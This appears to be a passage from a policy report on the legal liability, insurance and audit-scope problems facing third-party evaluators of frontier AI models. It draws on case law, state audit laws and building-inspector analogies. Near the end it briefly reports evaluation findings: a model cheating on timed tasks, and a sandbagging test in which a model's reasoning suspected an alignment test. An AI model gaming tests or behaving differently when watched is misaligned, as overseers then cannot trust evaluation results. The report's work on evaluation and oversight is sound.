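A non-profit AI evaluator could use some of these arguments, but not all. It could not argue that holding it liable would upset an international agreement on how developers and their customers should divide losses caused by AI, because there is no such agreement.

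The evaluator can also protect itself with a disclaimer. If the report's first page warned that the evaluator had tested only English requests and that only the developer should rely on the results, the software company would struggle to show that its reliance was justified. But the warning would have to be easy to find, and the developer would have to publish it with the favourable conclusion.

### The injured neighbour

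The cap does not apply to the neighbour because she never signed the contract, and she never read the report, so the disclaimer could not have warned her. British law bars businesses from using contract terms or notices to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence.

In the United States, her claim would probably rest on section 324A of the Second Restatement. It covers people who undertake a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. If they do it carelessly and someone is physically harmed, they can be liable in any of these situations:

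- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the victim;
- the harm resulted from the client's or the victim's reliance on their work.

The neighbour could argue that the developer relied on the report when it released the model. She would not need to have heard of the evaluator, and working for free would not exempt METR from section 324A.

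Courts have used similar reasoning against organisations that test products. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), an exploding fire extinguisher injured a man. Underwriters' Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, had approved the design. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim against Underwriters' Laboratories before trial.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because it had endorsed the shoes for its own commercial benefit and encouraged the public to trust them. The court did not allow her to hold the publisher liable without proof of carelessness. She had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes, so the case would help a consumer who chose a model because of an evaluator's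 endorsement more than it would help the neighbour.

*Hempstead* and *Hanberry* decided only that the claims could continue. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a jury's finding that the association, which inspected and accredited blood banks, was 30% responsible for William Snyder's HIV infection. Snyder contracted the virus from a transfusion in 1984, when the association had not recommended an available test that could have screened out some infected donors. The association was a non-profit and argued that its work resembled a government's, but the court refused to give it immunity.

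The British Court of Appeal was also more sympathetic to an injured person than the House of Lords had been to the cargo owners. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), it held that an inspector and an aviation association that had approved a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash.

An evaluator would still have good defences. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone for the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court applied section 324A and ruled for Dow Chemical, because its general research did not amount to an undertaking to make the implants safe. An evaluator hired to measure how often a filter blocks a fixed list of requests could similarly argue that it never took responsibility for whether the model was safe to release. An evaluator that recommended release would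 find this harder to argue.

The evaluator could also blame the hacker. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between someone else's carelessness and the injury. But the filter's purpose was to stop hackers, so a court could well decide that an attack was the danger the evaluator should have considered.

If the neighbour won, the amount the evaluator owed would depend on the state. Suppose a jury awarded her $6 million for medical costs and lost income and $4 million for pain and suffering, and found the evaluator 10% at fault. In California, the evaluator could owe the full $6 million if the developer were unable to pay, plus $400,000 for pain and suffering. In Illinois, a defendant less than 25% at fault generally owes only its own share, except for medical costs.

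Most frontier developers could pay such an award themselves, so the neighbour would have little need to collect from the evaluator. The developer might then seek a contribution from the evaluator, but a well-written liability cap could limit that claim because the developer agreed to it.

### The breast-implant lawsuits

Courts can disagree even when they are judging the same certifier and the same product. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German company that checked its quality system under European law. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the implants or PIP's business records.

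Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. In 2017 the European Court of Justice decided that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court said that the certification system was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020, however, the German court ruled in a health insurer's claim over its members' implants that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

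In 2013 a court in Toulon, France, held TÜV liable to distributors and to about 1,700 women. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 an appeals court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent.

These rulings depended on medical-device law, so they don't directly govern AI, but they show two problems an evaluator could face. A developer might deceive it, and patients or users might still expect it to have noticed. It might also work for years without knowing whether its inspections were thorough enough. Brundage and colleagues think it isn't yet feasible for an audit to rule out serious deception, so an evaluator should not imply that it has done so. It should also follow up anything suspicious, since ignoring a warning would make its position much worse.

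### What state audit laws add

States could settle some of these questions by law but have mostly left them open. The table summarises California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (both enacted in September 2026), Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Is an audit compulsory? | Evaluators' duties | Penalties | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Designated organisations must report annually; the state will set criteria for expertise and independence | Suspension or loss of designation | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |
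| California AB 1405 | No | Register from 2029, follow recognised standards, disclose limitations, keep records for 10 years | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General | No specific rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually from 2028 for large developers | Be competent and independent; follow accepted auditing standards | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Creates no right to sue |
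| New York RAISE Act | No | None specific to evaluators | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers | Creates no right to sue; leaves other remedies in place |

The California and New York laws do not give evaluators immunity or require them to carry insurance. Published summaries of the Illinois law, including LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), mention neither. Even when a law creates no right to sue, an injured person can normally still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

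CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the California bill, in which lawmakers reduced the protection for developers. At first, certification would have been a defence to a claim for injury or property damage. A later version created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. In the enacted law, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

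This change probably helps evaluators, because the neighbour can sue the developer instead. But her lawyers will examine the audit closely, because the developer can use it as evidence of its own care. The law also does not itself create liability solely for failing to meet a standard, though a court could still treat the failure as evidence of negligence.

AB 1405 gives evaluators more specific duties. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the evaluator must sign a statement that it followed the law and describe anything within the scope that it didn't assess, as well as any major gaps in its evidence or access. Disclosing these gaps makes it harder for readers to claim they expected more. If the evaluator in the example had not disclosed that it tested only in English, it might have broken the law as well as been careless. California courts can sometimes presume negligence when a defendant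 breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, but nobody yet knows whether they would do so here.

The law requires evaluators to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for frontier AI. Licensed accountants can meet many of the reporting and independence requirements by following their own profession's rules. Because they know those rules well, the work may be less uncertain for them than for a new evaluator. The law covers only audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so some voluntary evaluations will fall outside it.

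Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking developers to document their safety processes to making them show that those processes work.

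The Illinois law requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a detailed set of rules, but no equivalent exists for deciding how thoroughly to test an AI safeguard. If someone sued over the missed languages, expert witnesses would probably have to argue about what a competent evaluator would have done.

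CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that the law does not settle who will perform the audits, and liability could influence who does. A separate Illinois law protects licensed accountants from most negligence claims by people who aren't their clients, unless the accountant knew that a main purpose of the work was to benefit or influence the person suing. If that protection covers AI audits, which no court is known to have considered, an accounting firm would face less risk than METR for the same report.

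Compulsory audits might also widen the group of people who can sue. Under Section 552, anyone with a public duty to give information can be liable to everyone the duty was meant to protect. Illinois puts the duty to obtain an audit on the developer, so the evaluator could argue that it has no public duty itself. A customer could reply that the evaluator signed a report whose legal purpose was to protect the public. Section 552 covers only financial loss, so this argument matters more to the software company than to the neighbour.

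The developer publishes a high-level summary of the Illinois audit within 30 days. This adds to the evaluator's risk, because the developer might leave out a limitation that the evaluator carefully described. The evaluator should therefore ask to approve the summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The Act requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or organisation was responsible for a disaster. That party could be the developer's evaluator, particularly if the developer had publicly named it.

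A New York bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would require annual verification of large developers. The verifier would publish its own summary and check whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the verifier's own findings. Verifiers would have more control over their words than in Illinois, but because they would be addressing the public directly, they would find it harder to argue that only the developer should rely on the summary. The bill would create an accreditation system from 2029, with penalties for developers but no immunity for verifiers.

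California Governor Newsom's expert group was due to report in November 2026, but no report appears to be public yet. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the group was to consider embedded evaluation and whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Its public task did not specifically include liability, but standards could still reduce legal uncertainty because an evaluator that followed them could more easily show that it had been careful.

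### Should the law protect evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. An evaluator would receive protection only if it followed established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", presumably one in which a victim has nobody to sue.

They combine this with other ways of holding evaluators to account. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Evaluators would state the assumptions their findings depend on, and the findings would expire automatically when those assumptions stopped being true. In the example, the evaluator could have stated that its conclusion held only for requests in English and for the version of the filter it tested.

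Protecting evaluators from all lawsuits might make them less careful. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, makes a related argument in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He criticises a proposal to license private verification organisations and partly shield the developers they certify from liability, but much of what he writes also applies to protecting evaluators.

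Scholl thinks evaluators will compete on speed and cost and do the minimum the government requires. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to packages of bad loans before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that refused to give a top rating could lose the business to a competitor that would, while the agencies that gave them were penalized only years later and never enough to threaten their survival. Regulators fined the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, just $745,000.

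A supporter of safe harbors could reply that an evaluator that ignored best practices would lose the proposed protection and possibly its accreditation. The supporter could also cite *Bily*, in which the California Supreme Court doubted that greater liability would make audits much more accurate when the auditor depends on its client for information. And a developer that remains liable still has a reason to want an evaluator that finds real problems.

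This reply works only if the best practices are thorough and specific. If the agreed list did not include testing other languages, the evaluator in the example could have followed every item and kept its protection. If the list required only "reasonable" testing, a court would have to decide what that meant, and the evaluator would be almost as uncertain about its liability as before.

The case for protection also depends on who is suing. Courts already limit claims by investors and business customers, who can read the disclaimer, negotiate with the developer or commission their own tests. A law confirming those limits for AI evaluators would remove some uncertainty without taking much away from anyone.

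The neighbour could do none of those things. Protecting the evaluator from her claim is reasonable only if she can still recover damages from the developer, for example because the law requires the developer to pay for injuries that an audit should have prevented. Otherwise the law would encourage more audits by leaving her uncompensated when an audit is wrong.

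## Professional insurance and what happens when insurers withdraw

An evaluator unsure how a court would treat it can pay an insurer to bear part of the risk. Professional indemnity insurance replaces an unpredictable loss with a known premium, but only up to a set amount, for certain causes, and usually for one year at a time.

### How a policy divides the loss

Suppose an evaluator buys a policy with a limit of $5 million and a deductible (an "excess" in Britain) of $100,000. If a court orders it to pay $3 million, the evaluator pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the other $2.9 million. On a $12 million judgment, the insurer pays $5 million and the evaluator pays $7 million. Under many American policies, lawyers' fees also count towards the limit, so spending $1 million on a defence would leave $4 million for the judgment.

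Insurers use deductibles partly because an insured firm has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) describes their other methods, including charging riskier customers more, monitoring them, and refusing to insure those that don't follow certain practices.

An insurance policy's limit can apply to each claim or to all claims in a year. Insurance Times reported in 2019 that insurers which used to cover British construction firms for up to £10 million per claim had begun to cover them for only £10 million in total. A firm facing three claims of £6 million each in one year would have recovered £18 million under the old terms and £10 million under the new ones.

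Policies also have exclusions, which are causes of loss that the insurer won't pay for. Deliberate fraud is a common one. An exclusion for AI would be a minor nuisance to most accountants, but would leave an AI evaluator with very little cover.

Professional indemnity policies normally work on a claims-made basis, which means that the policy in force when a claim arrives has to cover it, not the one in force when the firm did the work. The law firm Browne Jacobson points out in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* that a claim can arrive long after the work was done.

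Suppose an evaluator publishes a report in 2026 and someone sues over it in 2029. The evaluator needs a 2029 policy that still covers its 2026 work. If its insurer added an AI exclusion in 2028, the evaluator has no cover for the lawsuit, even though it paid its 2026 premium. Policies usually let a firm notify the insurer of a problem before anyone sues, so that the current policy covers later claims about it, but the firm has to know about the problem. A firm that closes needs run-off cover, which pays claims about its past work.

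### Why a small policy may not change the decision

In the earlier worked example, a firm was offered an audit that would leave it $500,000 before legal costs, with a 5% chance of spending $1.5 million on its defence and a 1% chance of a $200 million judgment. Suppose an insurer offers to pay the whole defence and up to $20 million of the judgment. On average, it expects to pay $75,000 for lawyers and $200,000 for damages, so it charges $350,000, which also covers its own costs and profit.

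| | Average result without insurance | Average result with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with $2 billion | Loses $1.575 million | Loses $1.65 million |
| Evaluator with $5 million | Gains $375,000 | Gains $100,000 |

The large firm still declines, because it would have to pay the remaining $180 million itself. The small evaluator still accepts, but insurance makes it worse off on average. Most of its premium pays for damages it could never have paid itself, so the insurance mainly benefits the victim.

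The small evaluator might still buy the policy because its founders don't want to risk losing the organisation, or because a customer insists. The broker Superscript, which sells such policies, says in *AI & machine learning insurance* that many clients and investors contractually require AI businesses to hold enough cover.

An insurance requirement costs a small bidder more per contract. Suppose a customer asks for $10 million of cover, and the cheapest such policy costs $200,000 a year. A firm with 100 contracts can recover the premium by adding $2,000 to each. An evaluator with two contracts has to add $100,000 to each, and one that charges no fee has to ask its donors for the money.

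Sometimes a bidder can't buy the cover at any price. Roofing Today's *Building Safety Work Stopped by Professional Indemnity Insurance Restrictions CLC Survey Finds* (2021) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 firms by the Construction Leadership Council, a British industry body. A quarter were losing jobs because of the conditions and restrictions that insurers imposed. Designing Buildings' *Construction leadership council professional indemnity insurance survey 2022* summarises results from the same series of surveys, in which almost half of respondents had been turned down by at least three insurers. Premiums had risen nearly fourfold since the last renewal and averaged 4% of turnover. Firms in difficulty may have been more likely to respond, so these figures could overstate the problem.

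### Why frontier AI audits are hard to insure

An insurer usually sets a premium by looking at past claims, and there are almost none against AI evaluators. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people overstate this problem, because every new risk starts without a record. Insurers of early nuclear power stations had very little data, yet their estimate of one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation was roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout adds that AI systems are much cheaper to test than reactors.

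Trout is more worried about the speed of change. A claim from 2024 may be a poor guide to the risk from a model released in 2026, so even a growing record of claims might not help much. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but did this research before joining.

Another problem is the size of the largest losses. Trout gives the example of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide. An evaluator would probably owe only part of the damage from a disaster that large, but even 1% would be $100 million.

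Insurance also works best when losses are independent. A fire in Leeds doesn't make a fire in Bristol more likely, so an insurer can use premiums from one city to pay claims from the other. But if an evaluator misses a flaw in a popular model, every user is exposed to it at the same time. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb expects AI to make losses more severe, more uncertain and more likely to happen together. An evaluator that uses the same faulty test at several developers would add to this problem.

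There are also very few evaluators to share the cost. If 30 of them each paid $100,000 a year, their insurer would collect $3 million. A single payment of $200 million would use up more than 66 years of premiums, even if the insurer had no other expenses. An insurer could combine evaluators with other customers, but only if it were willing to let those customers' premiums pay for a risk it didn't understand.

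Better evaluation could make AI easier to insure. The broker Gallagher Re wrote in June 2026 that current tests of AI models "were not designed for underwriting", according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that insurers can't do much to promote AI assurance until the field develops further. Evaluators may therefore have to work without good insurance while they produce the evidence that would make it possible.

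### The AI insurance market in 2026

Three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). Another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that AI was too much of a "black box".

One exclusion that Berkley drafted for professional and directors' policies removes cover for claims arising from anyone's use or development of AI, so it would apply to the developer's model as well as the evaluator's own software. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Insurers file exclusions so that they can refuse such claims, but they don't necessarily add them to every policy, so the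 filings don't show how many customers have lost cover.

By the summer of 2026, most insurers had decided not to cover AI liability for the time being, Insurance Thought Leadership reported. The author, insurance consultant Joerg Proeve, described the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as "immaterial". He named a few specialists:

- Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay if a model's performance falls below an agreed level.
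- Armilla sells separate AI liability policies and has evaluated more than 500 AI systems.
- AIUC certifies an AI system before it offers insurance.
- Testudo bases its prices on records of AI lawsuits.

These products are mainly for companies that build or use AI. No insurer is known to sell a policy written for AI evaluators, though an evaluator could have negotiated one privately. The nearest alternative is probably ordinary errors and omissions insurance for technology companies, which Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox sell with an AI clause. They base premiums on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without testing any models.

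That could make a policy cheap for a small evaluator, but the insurer might refuse to sell one if the evaluator described its work accurately. If the evaluator instead said that it did software consulting and then ran a test in which a model attacked a stranger's network, the insurer might refuse to pay the claim.

How much cover an AI company can buy is unclear. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, but another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced. If developers that size can't get enough cover, an evaluator is unlikely to find a policy that would pay for a disaster.

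### England's private building inspectors

Inspectors in other industries have lost their insurance after a disaster. On June 14, 2017, a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Insurers then became much more cautious about insuring anyone who inspected buildings, including people who had never worked on Grenfell.

Builders in England could have their work checked by the local council or by a private company called an approved inspector. The law required approved inspectors to hold government-approved insurance, and any that lost it had to stop work. An official letter from 2017, *Revised Criteria for Schemes of insurance for AIs*, explained that they needed insurance because they didn't have the financial strength of a council.

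Only two brokers offered suitable policies. Howden had 20% of the market and Griffiths & Armour had 80%, according to Knight Frank's *Approved Inspectors* (2019). Howden's insurer withdrew at the end of 2018. In May 2019, Griffiths & Armour said its insurer would not take on new customers, although it later agreed to consider applications individually and at least one inspector switched to Griffiths & Armour.

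Aedis Regulatory Services, which was checking 12,000 construction projects, could not find a replacement insurance policy. Its managing director told Luke Barratt of Inside Housing in July 2019 that Griffiths & Armour didn't want such a large client. He also said Howden had offered cover on different terms, which the government had refused to approve. Aedis filed for liquidation and went from 120 staff to eight.

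Another 14 of the country's 95 approved inspectors held policies through Howden. Councils could not legally take over a project until the inspector published a cancellation notice, and many inspectors left without publishing one. Barry Turner, of the organisation that represents council inspectors, told Barratt that, as far as he knew, work on these sites was continuing with nobody checking it.

The inspectors' trade body, which wanted the government to relax the rules, told Insurance Times that three inspectors had already stopped trading. It forecast that the total would reach 15 by the end of October, affecting 15% of live construction projects. The register still had 87 inspectors in about May 2021, according to Kennedys' *Shortage of Approved Building Inspectors*. The net loss of eight firms was smaller than forecast, but new firms may have replaced some that closed, and the number of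 firms doesn't show how much work they could do.

The government was slow to intervene. In July 2019, Kit Malthouse's ministerial answer to Parliament, *Professions* (2019), called insurance "principally a matter for those professionals and their insurers". By November the housing ministry had changed its position. According to MHCLG's *Changes to Structure of Approvals and Schemes of Insurance for Approved Inspectors* (2019), it allowed larger firms larger deductibles, set automatic run-off cover at six years and permitted some restrictions on what a policy covered.

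Inspectors that kept their insurance also took on less risk. Evans (2021), in *Griffiths & Armour Insurance Schemes for Approved Inspectors*, told the firms' clients that policies arranged by Griffiths & Armour no longer covered new collateral warranties from July 2021. These are contracts that give an outsider, such as a tenant or lender, a right to sue the inspector. The policies also didn't cover contract duties beyond the standard ones. In return, insurers agreed to a narrower exclusion for cladding, according to Griffiths & Armour's *Approved Inspectors*.

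This still wasn't enough to attract more insurers. The approved scheme in Wales was due to end in August 2022, which would have left inspectors unable to comply with the law, according to the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Building Safety Act 2022 (Consequential Amendments) (Approved Inspectors)* (2022). Section 48 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* had already removed the requirement for government-approved policies. Inspectors could now buy whatever cover insurers would sell, though their professional register still required them to be insured.

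In *Approved Inspectors Information Alert*, Griffiths & Armour warned its clients in August 2022 that new policies would probably exclude claims about past fire-safety work and replace the limit on each claim with one overall limit. It expected to offer terms to most clients but could not promise them to all. An inspector that had bought insurance every year could still be unable to get cover for a building it had approved in 2015.

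It is unclear whether the supply of inspectors recovered, because the old register closed and a new regulator had taken over by October 2024.

The inspectors resemble AI evaluators in some important ways. They were a small, specialised group paid by the companies they inspected, and insurers worried about a disaster that most inspectors had nothing to do with. But the law made inspectors stop work when they lost their insurance. The California and New York laws on AI audits have no such rule, so an evaluator could legally continue without insurance if its board, donors and clients agreed. Builders could also turn to councils, whereas an AI developer that lost an embedded evaluator would have few alternatives.

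### Building surveyors in Australia

Australia faced the same problem at about the same time and dealt with it differently. In 2014 a cigarette on a balcony started a fire that spread up the cladding of the Lacrosse apartment building in Melbourne. In February 2019 a tribunal in the state of Victoria awarded the owners about A$5.7 million and held the building surveyor, who had approved the plans, responsible for 33% of it, or about A$1.9 million.

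Insurers had already started to exclude cladding from surveyors' policies. By mid-2019, policies without this exclusion were very hard to buy. Surveyors in several states needed a policy without the exclusion to stay registered, and many faced having to stop work when theirs expired.

New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland changed their rules in 2019 to let surveyors work with policies that excluded cladding. This kept surveyors in business but left them without cover for cladding claims. A surveyor who made a mistake about cladding would have to pay for it personally or go bankrupt, and the apartment owners might get nothing. Victoria set up a A$600 million programme to replace dangerous cladding, so taxpayers took on part of the cost. There appears to be no national count of how many surveyors stopped work or began to refuse buildings with cladding.

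This solution would be much less useful to an AI evaluator. A surveyor with a cladding exclusion is still insured for drains, stairs and every building without cladding, whereas a broad AI exclusion would leave an evaluator insured for almost none of its work. A narrower exclusion, such as one for hacking tests, would be closer to the Australian case. The evaluator could then continue its other work, but it might give up the most dangerous tests.

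### External wall assessors and the state-backed scheme

The British government went further for another group of inspectors and insured them itself. After the Grenfell Tower fire, banks became reluctant to lend to buyers of flats in tall buildings. In December 2019 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) and other industry bodies introduced a form called EWS1, on which a qualified professional states whether a building's external walls need work. The form is for valuing flats and is not a safety certificate.

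Many of the people qualified to sign the EWS1 form couldn't get insurance for it, according to the Government Actuary's Department. In a survey by the IFSM, a professional body for fire safety managers, only six respondents had suitable cover for cladding inspections. In June 2020 the IFSM advised its members not to use the form in case doing so affected their insurance. Surveyors had a similar problem, because RICS's standard policy terms for 2021 let insurers exclude EWS1 work.

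Inside Housing reported that the number of chartered fire engineers able to sign the form for any building fell from 291 to 212 in eight months. It is unclear whether insurance caused the drop, since some engineers may have retired or left their professional body. The number who were qualified but unwilling to sign could have been higher or lower than the drop suggests.

The government announced a state-backed insurance scheme in February 2021 but did not launch it until September 2022. A private insurer sold the policies and the government agreed to pay the claims. Ministers accepted a liability with no upper limit, which government actuaries expected to cost about £100 million, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022).

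The scheme solved the problem that claims-made policies create. For a single premium, an assessor got at least 15 years of cover for each assessment and never had to renew it or buy run-off cover, according to the government's guidance, *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance (PII) Scheme*. In return, assessors had to be on a register of qualified professionals and follow PAS 9980, a published method for assessing the fire risk of external walls. The government also audited their work.

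Few people bought the policies. The government closed the scheme on October 30, 2023, after 13 months, because its research showed that assessors could now buy broader cover from private insurers at a competitive price. According to MHCLG's *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance Scheme* (2025), the most the government could still lose was £70 million, less than it had originally expected to lose. Premiums were meant to cover the scheme's full cost, but they might not because so few policies were sold, and claims are possible until 2038.

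Private cover therefore returned, but the scheme may be only part of the reason. The ministry said that its actions had helped the market and that sales had been low because the market was improving. Lenders had meanwhile begun to accept other documents in place of EWS1 forms, which reduced the need for assessors. The ministry didn't say in its account how many assessors were working when the scheme closed.

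A similar scheme for AI evaluators would be harder to price. The number of buildings and assessments limited the government's exposure to external walls, and PAS 9980 gave it a reasonable way to judge whether an assessor had been careful. AI evaluators have no equivalent standard, and one mistaken report could affect millions of users. A delay would also matter more, because developers could release several generations of models while evaluators waited for cover, if the wait from announcement to launch was 19 months, as it was for the assessors.

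### Audit firms that work without full cover

An organisation can also accept risks that insurers won't, as the largest accounting firms have done. In a 2006 report for the European Commission, *Study on the Economic Impact of Auditors' Liability Regimes*, the consultancy London Economics found that the amount of insurance available to these firms for very large claims had fallen sharply. The cover that the biggest firms could buy would have paid less than 5% of some of the larger claims against them.

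If insurance covered 5% of a €1 billion claim, it would pay €50 million, and the firm and its partners would have to pay the remaining €950 million. London Economics was concerned that partners might leave once a large payment reduced their income, so a firm could collapse before it ran out of money.

The audit firms relied partly on captives, insurance companies that they own. A captive lets a firm save for future claims and spread their cost over several years, but the firm still pays with its own money. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that EU countries limit auditors' liability, partly because insurance could not solve the problem.

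None of this made the large audit firms leave the market, since they could spread the cost over the fees from thousands of audits. An AI evaluator with two or three clients couldn't save enough in a captive insurer to pay even a $50 million judgment.

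## Uncertain scope and delayed payment

An evaluator can lose money on an audit even if nobody sues it. The work may grow after the evaluator signs the contract, or the developer may pay so late that the evaluator runs out of cash.

### How an audit changes after signing

Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly arguing about the scope of their agreement less than three weeks after announcing it. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI considered the work limited to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

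Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented Apollo's access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit is. The two accounts may describe the same access. A team could spend months reading the records of one very large training run and still see only one part of one model's training.

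Apollo had agreed to assess four claims about subversion, only one of which concerns training. The rewards and reasoning recorded during a training run could help Apollo determine whether training gave a model an incentive for subversion. They would be of little help in determining whether models had attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, which would require records of that use. Researchers at Nightingale expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

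Apollo knew about part of this risk when it signed. EconoTimes reported that Apollo had said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described "scoped rules of access", but the agreement left many details for later. OpenAI described Apollo's work as having two stages and listed the access for the first. An evaluator that has to ask for the remaining access must keep paying its staff while it waits for an answer.

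The model can also change during the job. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that a developer may change a model so much during a 20-day test that the version being tested no longer resembles the one released. The evaluator then has to repeat its tests or publish results about a model that nobody will use.

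Schedules also change. In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027. There is no sign that this disrupted an audit, but an evaluator that had reserved staff for the new model would have had to reassign them. A rushed release leaves evaluators too little time, as SecureBio found when it had only four days with Astra.

Finally, a test can produce a result that calls for more tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples:

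- METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
- Britain's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising when the budget ran out.
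- Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs in 52% of samples that it suspected a test of its alignment.

In each case, the first result would have misled readers or left out something important. The extra work takes time and computing power, and an evaluator can't know in advance how much.

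### What each level of access can support

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, based on what an evaluator can see and do. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues instead describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
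| AL1 | The model's answers and written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, and basic information about training and safeguards | Whether the tests found obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| AL2 | The ability to retrain the model on chosen data, the probabilities behind its answers, and details of the developer's own tests | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
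| AL3 | The model's internal calculations, a detailed breakdown of its training data, and full internal test reports | The most accurate estimate of risk, with a check on the developer's own results |

If a model refuses every question about making a toxin, an evaluator with AL1 access can test whether it could help someone make one by asking a version that has had no training to refuse. Dangerous help from that version would confirm the capability. If the version gives none, the evaluator may still have asked the wrong questions, because nobody can try every prompt.

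With AL2 access, the evaluator can retrain the model on similar material and see whether the ability appears. With AL3 access, the evaluator can also look inside the model for signs that it is concealing the ability. Even then, the evaluator couldn't prove that the ability was absent, but would have ruled out more reasons the tests might have missed it.

The study found no case of an outside evaluator testing a closed commercial model with the internal access that AL3 requires. It argues that developers could offer AL2 now. It bases the levels on public information and its own reading of the EU's Code of Practice, so they don't settle what the Code requires.

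Short evaluations also limit what evaluators can conclude. All three levels call for at least 20 business days, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. More documents don't make up for this if the evaluator has no time to read them. Deeper access can save some time, because an evaluator that sees the probabilities behind a model's answers needs fewer samples. But building a new test still takes weeks.

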